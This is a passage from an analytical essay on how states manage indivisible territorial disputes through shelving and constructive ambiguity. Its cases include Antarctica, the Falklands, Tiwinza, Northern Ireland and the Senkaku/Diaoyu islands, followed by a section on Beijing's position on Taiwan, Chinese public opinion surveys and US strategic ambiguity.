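An American offer to recognise Iran's right to enrich would help to separate these explanations. If Iran's leaders hold that right sacred, the offer should make them much more flexible about the uranium, but it should change little if they mainly want deterrence. Neither of the Iranian experiments included such a symbolic concession, but the 2015 agreement came close by accepting that Iran would enrich. Iran then sent most of its uranium abroad. That outcome also fits a government trading its uranium for sanctions relief, and Iran's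 leaders made the trade before the United States abandoned the agreement.

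## How have states managed disputes they could not divide?

The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran enrich uranium without requiring the United States to agree that Iran had a right to do so. Governments have often handled disputed land in a similar way, through shelving or constructive ambiguity. Shelving means agreeing to leave a sovereignty claim unresolved while cooperating on other matters. Constructive ambiguity means deliberately choosing vague wording that each side can read as consistent with its own claim. Neither technique divides the stake or compensates a side for giving it up, so states can use either one even when a stake is both indivisible and sacred.

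### Antarctica: making activity worthless as evidence

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlap. The United States and Russia have made no claims but maintain that they have a basis for making them, according to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*. Under international law, a state can strengthen its title to land by acting as its owner without objection from others, so each claimant had reason to resist whatever its rivals did there. In 1952, an Argentine party fired over the heads of British men landing at Hope Bay.

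Twelve governments dealt with this problem in Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Under its first paragraph, reprinted in full in the National Archives of Australia's *Antarctic Treaty*, a state that joins doesn't give up its own claim, and it doesn't accept or reject anyone else's. Under the second paragraph, in the United Nations Treaty Series (1961), nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can serve as "a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim", and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Britain can therefore ignore an Argentine weather station on land that Britain claims without weakening its claim.

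In return, the parties to the Antarctic Treaty got a continent open to scientists and closed to military operations and nuclear tests. The treaty has been in force since 1961. Argentina and Britain both stayed in it when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and none of the fighting took place in the treaty area, south of 60°S.

Antarctica was an easy case in some respects because it had no native population, would have been expensive to garrison, and had little that anyone could profitably extract. Still, the claimants haven't lost interest. In late 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to one of its bases so that her child would be born there, which suggests that it wanted evidence for its claim in case the Antarctic Treaty ended.

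### The Falklands: talking without conceding

Britain and Argentina borrowed much of this wording for the Falklands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas. After the war, Britain refused to discuss sovereignty, and Argentina feared that discussing anything else would imply that sovereignty was settled. Talks in Berne in 1984 collapsed when Argentina raised sovereignty.

Britain and Argentina managed their dispute over sovereignty of the Falkland Islands by agreeing that their talks would not affect either side's claim. Under their *Joint Statement of 19 October 1989*, nothing in the talks would count as a change in either country's position or as recognition of the other's. No action taken to carry out the results would "constitute a basis for affirming, supporting, or denying" either position.

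The two governments restored consular relations, lifted their remaining trade restrictions and agreed to reopen air and sea links. They also dropped all claims for damage from the war and set up a working group on fisheries. They restored full diplomatic relations four months later, in the *Joint Statement of 15 February 1990*. According to PA-X, a database of peace agreements, Britain also agreed to help relatives of the Argentine dead visit their graves on the islands.

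The formula protects only the talks and what follows from them, while Article IV covers everything anyone does in Antarctica. On the day of the 1989 statement, Britain announced it would extend the territorial sea around the islands from three nautical miles to twelve, and it still kept Argentine warships and aircraft out of a larger zone. Unilateral steps like these caused trouble later. In 2007, Argentina withdrew from an oil exploration agreement after Britain had issued licences on its own.

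The formula has lasted, and Argentina's Foreign Ministry, in *Present situation*, still describes it as covering all meetings between the two countries on practical matters. Dodds and Manóvil describe how it also helped them deal with an unexpected problem in 1999, when Chile suspended the islands' air link to South America because Britain had detained Chile's former dictator, Augusto Pinochet. By July, Britain and Argentina had agreed on a new joint statement. But cooperation has varied with changes of government in Argentina. In 2023, the Argentine government abandoned a package of measures that its predecessor had accepted in 2016.

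Shelving the dispute hasn't weakened Argentina's claim. In 1994, five years after the first statement, Argentina wrote the recovery of the islands into its constitution as a permanent goal. The British garrison has probably done more to prevent another war than any diplomatic wording. The formula let the two countries trade and fly to each other while Argentina held a claim it would not give up.

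### Tiwinza: ownership without sovereignty

Ecuador and Peru fought over their jungle border in 1941, 1981 and 1995. In the 1995 war, Peru could not dislodge Ecuadorian soldiers from Tiwinza, the site of some of the fiercest fighting, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tiwinza*. Ecuadorians came to see Tiwinza as a national symbol, though it lay on land that Peru claimed.

By October 1998 the presidents of Ecuador and Peru had drafted treaties on trade, navigation and border integration but could not agree on the last stretches of the border. They asked Argentina, Brazil, Chile and the United States, the guarantors of a 1942 border protocol, to propose a settlement. The guarantors would do so only if both congresses first voted to accept their proposal as binding.

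The *Guarantor Presidents' Letter* (1998) gave Peru sovereignty over Tiwinza and gave Ecuador one square kilometre of it as private property, free of charge. The transfer "will not affect sovereignty". Peru may not expropriate the land, and Ecuador may not sell it. Ecuador may not station police or troops there, but it may hold memorial ceremonies after coordinating them with Peru. A public road up to five metres wide would connect the plot to Ecuador. Each country would also create a nature reserve on its side of the nearby border. The two reserves would share a name and have no new military posts.

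This worked because the two countries wanted different things from the same hill. Peru wanted the border where it believed the 1942 protocol had put it. Ecuador had little prospect of getting the border it wanted, but it could at least honour its dead where they had fallen. The plot had almost no material value, so granting it resembled the symbolic concessions that reduced opposition in the experiments on Israelis and Palestinians.

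The procedure also helped both presidents at home, since each could tell critics that the guarantors had decided. It may have been partly for show, because the governments had already negotiated secretly over Tiwinza. The procedure didn't prevent all opposition. Peru's foreign minister resigned during the negotiations, and people rioted in Iquitos, Peru, when they learned the terms.

The settlement has held since 1998, and the two states have worked to remove the landmines both had planted, according to *Tiwinza* (2022), an article in an Ecuadorian university journal. Ecuador had gained trade and access to the Amazon's rivers, and would have lost both by attacking. Without that incentive, Powell's reasoning about arbitration would lead us to expect trouble, because nothing physically stopped the disappointed side from fighting again. The settlement also ended the sovereignty dispute instead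 of postponing it, as happened in the other cases here.

### Northern Ireland: one text, two readings

Northern Ireland can belong to the United Kingdom or to a united Ireland, but not to both. The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 left it in the United Kingdom for as long as a majority of its people wanted that. Unionists could read this as a guarantee of the union, and nationalists as a legal way to leave it. Ireland replaced the territorial claim in its constitution with an aspiration to unity by consent.

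The agreement also contains a procedure for changing Northern Ireland's status. The British minister responsible for Northern Ireland must call a referendum if "it appears likely to him" that a majority would vote for a united Ireland. If the vote fails, at least seven years must pass before another. Nationalists who lose can therefore hope to win later, which makes losing easier to accept than in Powell's single draw. Unionists would have less reason for such hope after a loss, because the agreement contains no procedure for returning to the United Kingdom after unification. The agreement also doesn't define "likely", and no minister has called a vote under it.

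Negotiators were even vaguer about weapons. The parties promised "to use any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) signed nothing, and its political ally, Sinn Féin, could say it had promised only to try. Many unionists, however, believed Sinn Féin could not join the government until the IRA began to disarm.

This disagreement delayed the new power-sharing government until December 1999, and Britain suspended it ten weeks later and again from 2002 to 2007. The IRA finished disarming in 2005, five years late. A dissident group's bomb killed 29 people in Omagh in August 1998, but the war did not resume. The vague wording on weapons caused much more trouble than the two readings of sovereignty, probably because disarmament required someone to act by a certain date. People could keep disagreeing about the union's future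 without anyone having to act.

### The Senkaku/Diaoyu islands: leaving it to the next generation

Japan administers a group of small uninhabited islands northeast of Taiwan that China and Taiwan also claim. Japan calls them the Senkaku, and China calls them the Diaoyu. The Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping brought them up near the end of a meeting with Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda in Tokyo on 25 October 1978. In the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting between Prime Minister Fukuda and Vice Premier Deng* (1978), Deng says that "our generation may not have enough wisdom to resolve it" but that the next probably will. Fukuda thanked him for the exchange of views and didn't mention the islands.

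Deng went further at a press conference that day. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Senkaku Islands* (2013), quotes him as saying that both countries had promised in 1972, when they established relations, and again in 1978 to leave the matter aside. He said he didn't mind if they shelved it for ten years.

The ministry denies that Japan agreed to this on either occasion. In its record of the 1972 talks, Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka asks about the islands and Premier Zhou Enlai replies that he doesn't want to discuss them. But the record may be incomplete. *The Japan-China Confrontation Over the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands* (Drifte, 2014) reports that the head of the ministry's China division later admitted deleting Tanaka's answer, "Let's discuss it another time". In The Japan Times' *Japan, China agreed to shelve Senkaku row in 1970s, Nonaka says* (2013), a veteran of Japan's ruling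 party says Tanaka told him that Japan and China had shelved the issue.

These recollections are fairly good evidence of a tacit understanding, because the men who gave them were contradicting their own government. But they don't show that the two sides understood it the same way. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Set aside dispute and pursue joint development*, lists four elements of Deng's approach, and the first is that the territory belongs to China. Japan's official position is that there is no dispute to set aside.

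The understanding helped China and Japan establish relations and sign a peace treaty, and it held for more than thirty years. Fravel (2016), in *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands*, thinks deterrence was the most important reason, since China could not have taken the islands from Japan, and trying would have risked war with the United States. Both governments also worked to keep the dispute quiet. Japan built no military installations on the islands and leased three of them in 2002, partly to keep Japanese nationalists away. China restricted protests and stopped activists from sailing to the islands. Between 1987 and 2005, the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran only 29 articles with the islands' name in the title.

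But nobody had defined the status quo that both sides were supposed to preserve. Drifte argues that the law of the sea made this worse in the 1990s, because it required governments to draw maritime boundaries and gave them reason to fear that silence would look like consent. China named the islands as its territory in a 1992 law. When Japan's prime minister protested by referring to an understanding with Deng, his foreign ministry issued a correction denying that one existed.

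### How the understanding failed, 2010–2012

On 7 September 2010, a Chinese trawler near the islands collided with two Japanese coast guard ships while trying to escape them. Japan had usually deported intruders within 48 hours without charging them under Japanese law. This time it arrested the captain for obstructing officials. To China, prosecuting him in a Japanese court would be a new exercise of sovereignty.

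Beijing was fairly restrained at first. It suspended talks on gas fields, but it suppressed protests at home and privately asked Tokyo to "just get this settled without a fuss", according to Hall's *More Significance than Value* (2019). Japan released the crew on 13 September but extended the captain's detention on the 19th. China then froze high-level contacts and arrested four Japanese citizens, and Premier Wen Jiabao publicly threatened "further measures". Japan released the captain on the 24th. Newspapers reported that China had also cut off rare earth exports, but Fravel notes that Japanese customs data show no clear drop.

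Fravel also describes Foreign Minister Seiji Maehara's denial of any shelving agreement as part of the standoff, dating it to 21 September. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates what appears to be the same statement to 21 October, after the captain had returned home. If the ministry is right, the denial can't have contributed to the September escalation, though it may have hardened Chinese views afterwards. China soon began sending patrol ships to the area about once a month.

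The second crisis began in April 2012, when Tokyo's nationalist governor, Shintaro Ishihara, announced that the city would buy three of the islands from their private owner and build on them. The public donated more than a billion yen within two months, according to International Crisis Group's *Dangerous Waters* (2013). Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda feared that construction would cause a much larger crisis, so he decided the national government should buy the islands first. He hoped to buy them quietly, but a newspaper revealed the plan in July. In August, activists from Hong Kong landed on one of the islands, and Japanese activists followed five days later, as Norris (2014) recounts in *Explaining Recent Senkaku/Diaoyu Tensions*.

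Noda and President Hu Jintao spoke for about ten minutes at a summit in early September. The Japanese assumed that Hu knew the purchase was imminent, while the Chinese believed they could still talk Noda out of it. Japan announced the purchase on 10 September. The same day, China declared the baselines from which it would measure a territorial sea around the islands. This put the islands under Chinese administration in Chinese law and obliged China's agencies to patrol there. Chinese government ships, which had entered the islands' territorial waters only four times before that month, began to do so regularly.

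Japanese officials saw the purchase as a transfer of property "from the left hand to the right", with no effect on sovereignty. A Chinese military analyst told International Crisis Group that this view was legally correct but that the purchase still broke the agreement to shelve the dispute. The two governments had no text they could use to settle the disagreement.

Misunderstanding is only part of the explanation. Many Chinese analysts had come to think that Japan was benefiting more from the arrangement, and China was now strong enough to challenge it. The International Crisis Group believes that China had planned its response in advance and used the purchase as an opportunity. Fravel thinks China was trying to stop Japan from strengthening its hold. Beijing's early restraint in 2010 fits Fravel's view better, while the speed of its response in 2012 suggests preparation. Both could be true,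 since a government may prepare a response to a move it fears.

The worked example shows how an arrangement can fail in this way. Suppose A holds the province and B accepts this because the cooperation it gets in return is worth 0.35 to it, while war is worth 0.3. If B's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.6, war becomes worth 0.5, and the cooperation is no longer enough. B might then demand a share of control, as China did with its patrols.

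Fravel found that the Diaoyu/Senkaku dispute had stabilised by late 2013, as China continued its patrols and Japan still left the islands undeveloped. Duan, in *China's Strategic Thinking on the Diaoyu/Senkaku Island Dispute*, predicts that the two countries will in practice keep shelving the dispute. But the new arrangement is more dangerous than the old one. A Chinese frigate approached the islands in June 2016, and Hall thinks Japan might well have authorised force if the ship had entered the islands' territorial waters.

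### The case against vagueness

Critics of constructive ambiguity argue that it can hide that the parties still disagree. The Northern Irish parties signed the same sentence about weapons and then spent years arguing over what they had promised. In 1967 the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied" in that year's war, and diplomats still disagree about whether this meant all of the territories.

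Vagueness can also reward a state for changing the situation in the disputed territory. As long as China kept quiet, Japan's daily administration of the islands strengthened Japan's legal position. China's patrols have since strengthened its own. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty removes this incentive, but Deng's remarks included no similar provision.

When one state later clarifies a vague agreement, the other can see it as betrayal. When Japan's foreign ministry denied that Japan had shelved anything, it may have thought it was only restating the law. China took each denial as an affront, and the purchase as final proof that Japan had never respected the understanding.

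Defenders reply that the realistic alternative was often no agreement at all. If Tanaka had insisted on a clear answer about the islands in 1972, he might have gone home without diplomatic relations. The United States and China likewise established relations without agreeing on Taiwan's status. A precise timetable for disarmament would not necessarily have disarmed the IRA sooner, since Sinn Féin might have refused to sign. China and Japan also gained a great deal from three decades of trade, even though a crisis followed.

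This is a persuasive case for signing, but it doesn't excuse neglecting the agreement afterwards. China and Japan had more than thirty years to settle how to treat a captured fisherman or a sale of land, and they could have done so without mentioning sovereignty.

There is little systematic evidence on whether vague agreements last. The political scientist Page Fortna compared ceasefires after wars between states and found that peace lasted longer where the agreements contained stronger measures, such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions to handle incidents. This supports being precise about conduct, but it is weak evidence about vagueness over ownership, because two states can agree exactly where soldiers may stand without agreeing whose land it is. The finding that partial settlements make a full settlement more likely is also relevant, but many of those partial settlements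 were clear about what they covered.

A simple comparison of vague and precise agreements could understate or overstate how well vague wording works. Negotiators use vague wording in the hardest disputes, so vague agreements might fail more often even if the wording helps. People are also more likely to remember the Antarctic Treaty than a vague agreement that collapsed within a month, which could make vague wording look more successful than it is.

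### When shelving holds

Agreements to shelve a dispute seem to last longest when they state that nothing the parties do in the meantime will affect their claims. The agreements on Antarctica and the Falklands both include such a clause. It can only work if both governments admit that they have left something unresolved, which Japan would not do over the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands.

A clause shelving a dispute isn't enough if one side can easily seize the stake. Britain's garrison and the American alliance with Japan both made an attack unattractive, and the climate in Antarctica had much the same effect. Shelving can also break down if the two sides' relative strength changes. The side gaining power may be happy to wait, as China was in 1978, but its rival then has reason to strengthen its hold before the balance shifts.

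Private citizens and local officials, such as a trawler captain or a city governor, can also start a crisis that neither government wants. Governments that shelve a dispute therefore need rules for handling incidents and officials who know why those rules exist. By 2012, according to International Crisis Group, the private channels that had once kept the dispute over the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands quiet had largely disappeared.

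## Why does Beijing treat Taiwan as non-negotiable?

China's Communist government regards Taiwan as Chinese territory. It will negotiate over how to unify the island with the mainland and how much autonomy Taiwan would keep, but not over whether to unify. The Communists have never ruled Taiwan. When they won the civil war in 1949 and founded the People's Republic on the mainland, the Nationalists moved the government of the Republic of China to the island. Taiwan has had its own government and army ever since, and is now a democracy of 23 million people. The United States and China left their disagreement over Taiwan unresolved when they established diplomatic relations in 1979.

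### What Chinese law rules out

The preamble to China's 1982 constitution calls Taiwan part of the country's "sacred territory" and reunification the "inviolable duty" of all Chinese people. In 2005 China's legislature added a threat of force. Under the National People's Congress' *Anti-Secession Law* (2005), the state "shall employ non-peaceful means" in any of three situations:

- Supporters of independence make Taiwan secede, under any name or by any means.
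- Major incidents occur that would entail Taiwan's secession.
- The possibilities for peaceful reunification run out completely.

A declaration of independence would clearly meet the first condition. The other two leave a lot to Chinese leaders' judgement, because the law doesn't define a major incident or set a deadline for peaceful reunification. The cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can start an attack and then report it to the legislature's standing committee.

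The law may permit force without requiring it. A Global Times commentary (2026) quotes the Chinese text, which uses *dé* where the English translation uses "shall". In legal Chinese, *dé* usually means "may".

The law also lists matters open to negotiation, including a formal end to hostilities, the political status of Taiwan's authorities and the island's room for activity abroad. The government's 2022 white paper adds that Taiwan could keep its social system and private property, and that foreign countries could open consulates there with Beijing's approval. Beijing is therefore willing to divide control of Taiwan by function, as negotiators tried to do with the Temple Mount, but it insists on sovereignty. The functions seem to be ordinary bargaining matters, since Beijing has changed its offer. Its 1993 and 2000 white papers promised not to station mainland troops or administrators on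 the island, but the 2022 paper omits this promise.

Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, has tied unification to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", which he wants to complete by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. According to the white paper, the Taiwan question arose from national weakness and will be resolved as China recovers its strength. Japan took the island from the defeated Qing dynasty in 1895, so Chinese nationalists can see its separation from the mainland as a humiliation that hasn't ended. For someone who believes this, accepting compensation for Taiwan would be another humiliation.

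Xi's government is also less willing to wait on Taiwan than Deng was in the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands dispute, which he left for a wiser generation to settle. According to the white paper, political differences with Taiwan should not be "passed down from one generation to the next".

### Taipei's position

Taiwan's government answers that the People's Republic has never governed the island. *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan* (Chew, 2026) reports that after Xi raised the subject in Washington in September 2026, Taiwan's foreign ministry said only the people of Taiwan could decide their future. President Lai Ching-te has argued that Taiwan has no need to declare independence. *Conditional Preference in the Taiwan Strait* (Sun) quotes a 2017 statement in which he said it was already a sovereign and independent country named the Republic of China. This position lets Taipei reject Beijing's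 claim without making the declaration that would most clearly meet the law's first condition.

In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait*, 73% of Taiwanese favour maintaining the status quo. Support for unification has been about 15% at most in recent years, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Taiwan Public Opinion Polling Regarding Forced Unification with China*.

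Many Taiwanese people would still like better relations with Beijing. Xinhua's *Public opinion in Taiwan favors peace, exchanges* (2026) cites a Taiwanese poll in which nearly 60% supported taking the initiative in peace talks. In another poll that month, respondents preferred self-reliance to keep the island safe, but more chose goodwill towards Beijing than defence ties with the United States (Zhang, *More in Taiwan favour goodwill to Beijing over defence ties with US*, 2026).

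A Chinese spokesperson presented the first poll as evidence of growing awareness that Taiwan's welfare depends on reunification, among other things. But people can want talks without wanting unification. Focus Taiwan's *Majority reject 'one China principle,' but opposition drops* (2026) reports that a majority still reject Beijing's "one China principle" as a precondition for political talks, although that share has fallen sharply.

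Beijing also tries to encourage closer ties by offering economic benefits. In April 2026 Xi met Cheng Li-wun, leader of the opposition Nationalists (the Kuomintang, or KMT). China then offered to resume imports of Taiwanese grouper, squid and tuna, restore some flights, and advance plans for a bridge to the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu. The American Foreign Policy Council (2026) notes that it was unclear whether these measures could go ahead without Taipei's approval.

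Even Taiwanese who would accept autonomy under Chinese sovereignty have reason to doubt that it would last, because nobody could make Beijing keep its promises after unification. Beijing promised Hong Kong similar autonomy, but in 2020 it imposed a national security law there, and the authorities later jailed many opposition politicians. The white paper calls Beijing's changes in Hong Kong "appropriate improvements". Taipei therefore faces a serious commitment problem, whether or not Taiwan's citizens hold self-government sacred.

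### Does the Communist Party need Taiwan?

Some China specialists think Chinese leaders couldn't give up Taiwan even if they wanted to. In *China: Fragile Superpower* (2007), the political scientist Susan Shirk described a widespread belief in China that the Communist Party would fall if it let Taiwan become independent without a fight. The party justifies its rule partly by claiming to have ended a century of national humiliation, and losing Taiwan would undermine that claim. A leader's rivals within the party could also use the loss against him.

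The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Reunification by Force* quotes a 2013 statement that the party's survival depends on public support. A Lowy Institute commentary suggests that the white paper was written partly for Chinese nationalists who want their government to stand up to Washington. If these accounts are right, Chinese leaders may refuse to compromise even if they don't personally consider Taiwan sacred.

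Sceptics reply that the party created much of this pressure itself. The white paper dates the goal of reuniting with Taiwan to soon after the party's founding in 1921. But in 1936 Mao Zedong told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the Communists would support Taiwan's struggle for independence from Japan, as they would Korea's. The white paper instead cites an interview that Snow's wife, Nym Wales, conducted the following year, in which Mao spoke of liberating Taiwan.

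The party still tries to shape opinion. Brookings' *Chinese citizens' affection for Taiwanese may reduce risk of cross-Strait conflict* describes a recent television drama about Communist agents in Taiwan around 1949 and the party's censorship of online discussion. But a government can't necessarily undo a belief it has encouraged.

The party has also given up other claimed land and stayed in power. In earlier work, Fravel found that China had offered concessions in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, usually accepting less than half of the disputed land. In 2011 it settled with Tajikistan for about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed. Beijing therefore doesn't treat all territory as sacred, but these cases are weaker evidence about Taiwan, because Fravel found no similar willingness to give up sovereignty over Taiwan, Hong Kong or Macau.

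Perhaps the best evidence for the sceptics is that the party has survived without Taiwan since 1949. In 1973 Mao told Henry Kissinger that China could do without the island for the time being and let it come after a hundred years. China was patient partly because it lacked the ships to invade for decades. It was not always patient, however. It shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, and fired missiles into waters near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996.

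Both views could be right, because failing to gain Taiwan is different from visibly losing it. The party has survived without gaining Taiwan, but it has never had to face a visible loss. A failed invasion might also endanger the party, so even a leader who cared only about staying in power would have reason to prevent a declaration of independence and to avoid a war.

### What mainland Chinese tell pollsters

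Liu and Li (2023), in *Assessing Public Support for (Non-)Peaceful Unification with Taiwan*, tested how far ordinary people share the official position. They surveyed Chinese internet users in October 2020 and January 2021, with quotas to balance the sample. According to Kuan-Chen Lee (2023), in *Solving the Taiwan Issue*, 2,083 people took part, with more education than average and mostly from cities. They judged five policies separately:

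1. An all-out attack on Taiwan.
2. An attack on outlying islands such as Kinmen and Matsu to force Taiwan to accept unification.
3. Economic sanctions.
4. Maintaining the status quo while China grows stronger, until Taiwan seeks unification itself.
5. Separate governments, with unification not necessarily required.

An all-out attack was acceptable to 55% of respondents and unacceptable to 33%, while the rest were unsure. Three other policies each had 55% to 58% support. The fifth had only 22%, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Only 1% of respondents accepted war and rejected every other policy.

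Most respondents rejected permanent separation but were flexible about how to prevent it. They were less likely to support force if they expected heavy economic losses, many casualties or American intervention. Liu argues in the Bangkok Post that Beijing needn't feel compelled to get tougher, because the public would also accept milder policies.

The newest figures come from China Pulse, a twice-yearly survey by Emory University and the Carter Center, an American nonprofit. Its participants come from a Chinese company's panel, with quotas for age, sex and region. *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports the first two rounds, and the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) reports the third. Participants said whether they agreed that Taiwan "should not be unified by military force under any circumstances".

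| Survey dates | Participants | Rule out force | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 (pilot) | 1,428 | 51% | 29% |
| October 2025–January 2026 | 2,506 | 38% | 45% |
| April–June 2026, before Trump's visit to Beijing | About 2,500 in all | 32% | – |
| April–June 2026, after the visit | (same survey) | 40% | – |

The second round offered "neither agree nor disagree" as an answer, which may have reduced the share ruling out force, but this can't easily explain why the share who disagreed rose so much. If the survey reached similar numbers of similar people before and after Trump's visit, the increase after it looks too large to be sampling error alone. Newtalk suggests people may have been responding to Trump's delay of an arms sale to Taiwan and his talk of using it as a bargaining chip.

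If Taiwan formally declared independence, 81% of second-round respondents would support limited military operations against offshore islands such as Kinmen and Matsu, but only 32% would support a full-scale attack. In the third round, 77% supported attacking the islands and 59% supported a naval blockade. Half of second-round respondents thought force would only make the Taiwan issue worse, and 24% disagreed.

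Participants also gave reasons that match the government's nationalist account. Eighty percent said unification mattered because it would resolve a long-standing historical issue, and 71% cited a shared culture, while 45% cited Taiwan's semiconductor industry.

### Is Taiwan sacred to the public?

None of these surveys asked whether people would give up Taiwan for a great enough benefit, which is the usual question about sacred values. Most of Liu and Li's respondents rejected separation, which is consistent with a sacred value but could equally reflect a strong preference or a fear of American bases on the island.

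Opinions about using force change with the likely losses and with the news, so most people don't seem to treat fighting for Taiwan as an absolute duty. They may still see China's claim to the island as absolute. The Global Times commentary insists on this distinction, arguing that the public's wish for peace doesn't mean it tolerates independence.

People may also hide their views, and researchers use list experiments to estimate how often they do. Each person in one group sees a list of harmless statements and says only how many they agree with. A second group does the same with a list that adds one sensitive statement. If the average is 2.0 in the first group and 2.6 in the second, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has had to admit it.

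In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, support for the party exceeds 90% when people answer directly but is 50% to 70% in list experiments. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* finds gaps of 16 to 22 percentage points on four measures of regime support.

Subtracting 16 to 22 points from Liu and Li's 55% would leave 33% to 39% in favour of an all-out attack. Raymond Kuo of the RAND Corporation put the real figure lower, at perhaps 25%, according to the Taipei Times. But a correction based on support for the party may not apply here. Beijing officially prefers peaceful unification, so opposing an invasion isn't obviously disloyal. Accepting independence contradicts the constitution, so people probably hide that view more often than they hide opposition to an invasion, and the 22% who accepted the fifth policy may be an underestimate.

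Self-censorship may also distort comparisons between groups. In China Pulse, 54% of the lowest earners ruled out force, compared with about a quarter of the highest earners. A 2019 survey described in Taiwan Insight's *Support for Armed Unification with Taiwan among Chinese Urbanites* (2021) likewise found more support for force among privileged city dwellers. Success may make people more confident in China's power, but *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* also found that wealthy and urban respondents were especially likely to hide their views, perhaps because they have more to lose.

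Taiwan is such a sensitive subject that a 2025 telephone survey by the Chicago Council and the Carter Center avoided asking about force. It asked 1,002 people about their feelings instead, and 91% called the Taiwanese people friends of China. Brookings sees this affection as a reason for leaders to avoid war. The result is weaker evidence of willingness to let Taiwan go, since the question referred to the Taiwanese as "compatriots".

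### How ambiguity has helped keep the peace

Washington and Beijing have used constructive ambiguity to avoid settling the dispute. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the strait considered Taiwan part of China, and said it did not challenge that position. This accurately described the position of the two governments, since the Nationalists also claimed to rule all of China. It left out Taiwanese who disagreed but could not safely say so under martial law.

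In the communiqué that established diplomatic relations, the United States went a little further and acknowledged "the Chinese position" that Taiwan is part of China. American officials say that acknowledging a position doesn't mean accepting it. The Chinese version uses *chengren*, which can also mean "recognise", so Beijing can read the sentence as agreement.

Beijing and Taipei later found a similar formula. In 1992 semi-official organisations from the two sides discussed how to handle the phrase "one China" so that they could cooperate on practical matters. The Nationalists say the two sides agreed that there is one China but that each may interpret what this means. For the Nationalists, it means the Republic of China. Beijing says the agreement embodies its own one-China principle. The two sides signed no joint text on the point, and a Taiwanese official coined the name "1992 Consensus"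 only in 2000.

The formula was useful while both governments accepted it. Between 2008 and 2016, when the Nationalists held Taiwan's presidency, the two sides opened regular direct flights and signed a trade agreement, and their leaders met for the first time since 1949. But Lai's Democratic Progressive Party denies that there was a consensus, and Beijing cut official contact in 2016 after President Tsai Ing-wen, of the same party, declined to endorse it. In 2019, Xi made the formula harder to defend in Taiwan by discussing it alongside "one country, two systems", the arrangement used in Hong Kong.

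Washington is also vague about whether it would fight for Taiwan. This policy, known as strategic ambiguity, aims to discourage both a Chinese attack and a Taiwanese declaration of independence. Suppose that, relative to the status quo, attacking would be worth 0.3 to Beijing if the United States stayed out and −0.5 if it fought. Beijing does better not to attack if it thinks the chance of American intervention is above 37.5%. If declaring independence would be worth 0.2 to Taipei with American protection and −0.8 without it, Taipei does better not to declare it if it thinks that chance is below 80%. Both are therefore deterred if they share an estimate between 37.5% and 80%.

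This range shrinks as China's military grows stronger. If Beijing would lose only 0.1 from a war that also involved the United States, it would attack unless it thought the chance of American intervention was above 75%. American vagueness would then restrain both Beijing and Taipei only if they thought intervention was very likely but not certain.

Ambiguous wording is only part of the reason for peace, because the strait and American military power also made an invasion difficult. But it allowed the two sides to profit from peace. According to the white paper, their trade grew from $46 million in 1978 to $328 billion in 2021. A war would put much of that trade at risk.

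### "Oppose" or "not support"?

Xi and Trump met three times in 2026, and each time Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan. In Beijing in May, Xi warned that the two countries could come into conflict if they handled the issue improperly. Afterwards, Trump called a delayed $14 billion arms package for Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip". In Su's *Public sees no easing in pressure from China* (2026), nearly 80% of Taiwanese thought China had not reduced its military pressure since the meeting.

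At the White House on 24 September, Xi publicly urged Trump to "oppose" Taiwan's independence. American officials have usually said only that they "do not support" it, which leaves them neutral on any arrangement Beijing and Taipei reach peacefully. Gan and Jiang (2026) report in *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* that China had made the same request privately in 2025, and that Xi had made it to President Biden in 2024. Jennifer Welch, a former White House official, told them that "opposing" independence implies actively working to contain its supporters. She expected Beijing to use a change in wording to weaken Taiwan's confidence in American support.

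Trump said afterwards that he and Xi hadn't talked about Taiwan very much, and American officials said policy had not changed. This preserved the ambiguity about whether the United States would defend Taiwan, but Trump's readiness to treat the weapons as a bargaining chip may have weakened it. Biden had said openly that the United States would defend Taiwan, which raised expectations that it would. Beijing may refuse to trade its own claim while trying to negotiate an end to American support for Taiwan, since Washington doesn't claim the island and could accept something else in return.

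Xi's public request was milder by the time he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the United States must "keep doing the right thing" to avoid great turbulence in relations (ABC News, *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan*, 2026), and China's account of the meeting didn't mention arms sales (AsiaOne, *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan*, 2026). China's state news agency reported that Trump said the United States "does not support" independence (Outlook India, *Trump Xi Taiwan*, 2026), so even by Beijing's account he had kept the old wording. But the White House was still holding up the arms package, which Congress had approved in January, and a long delay could damage Taiwan's confidence as much as a change in that wording.

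## Does Taiwan's chip industry make the dispute easier or harder to settle?

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, so a war over the island would damage economies far away. The industry gives all the governments involved a reason to avoid war, but it doesn't make sovereignty easier to settle. Washington and Beijing are both trying to depend less on Taiwan's factories, which could weaken this reason to avoid war.

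### How much the world depends on Taiwan

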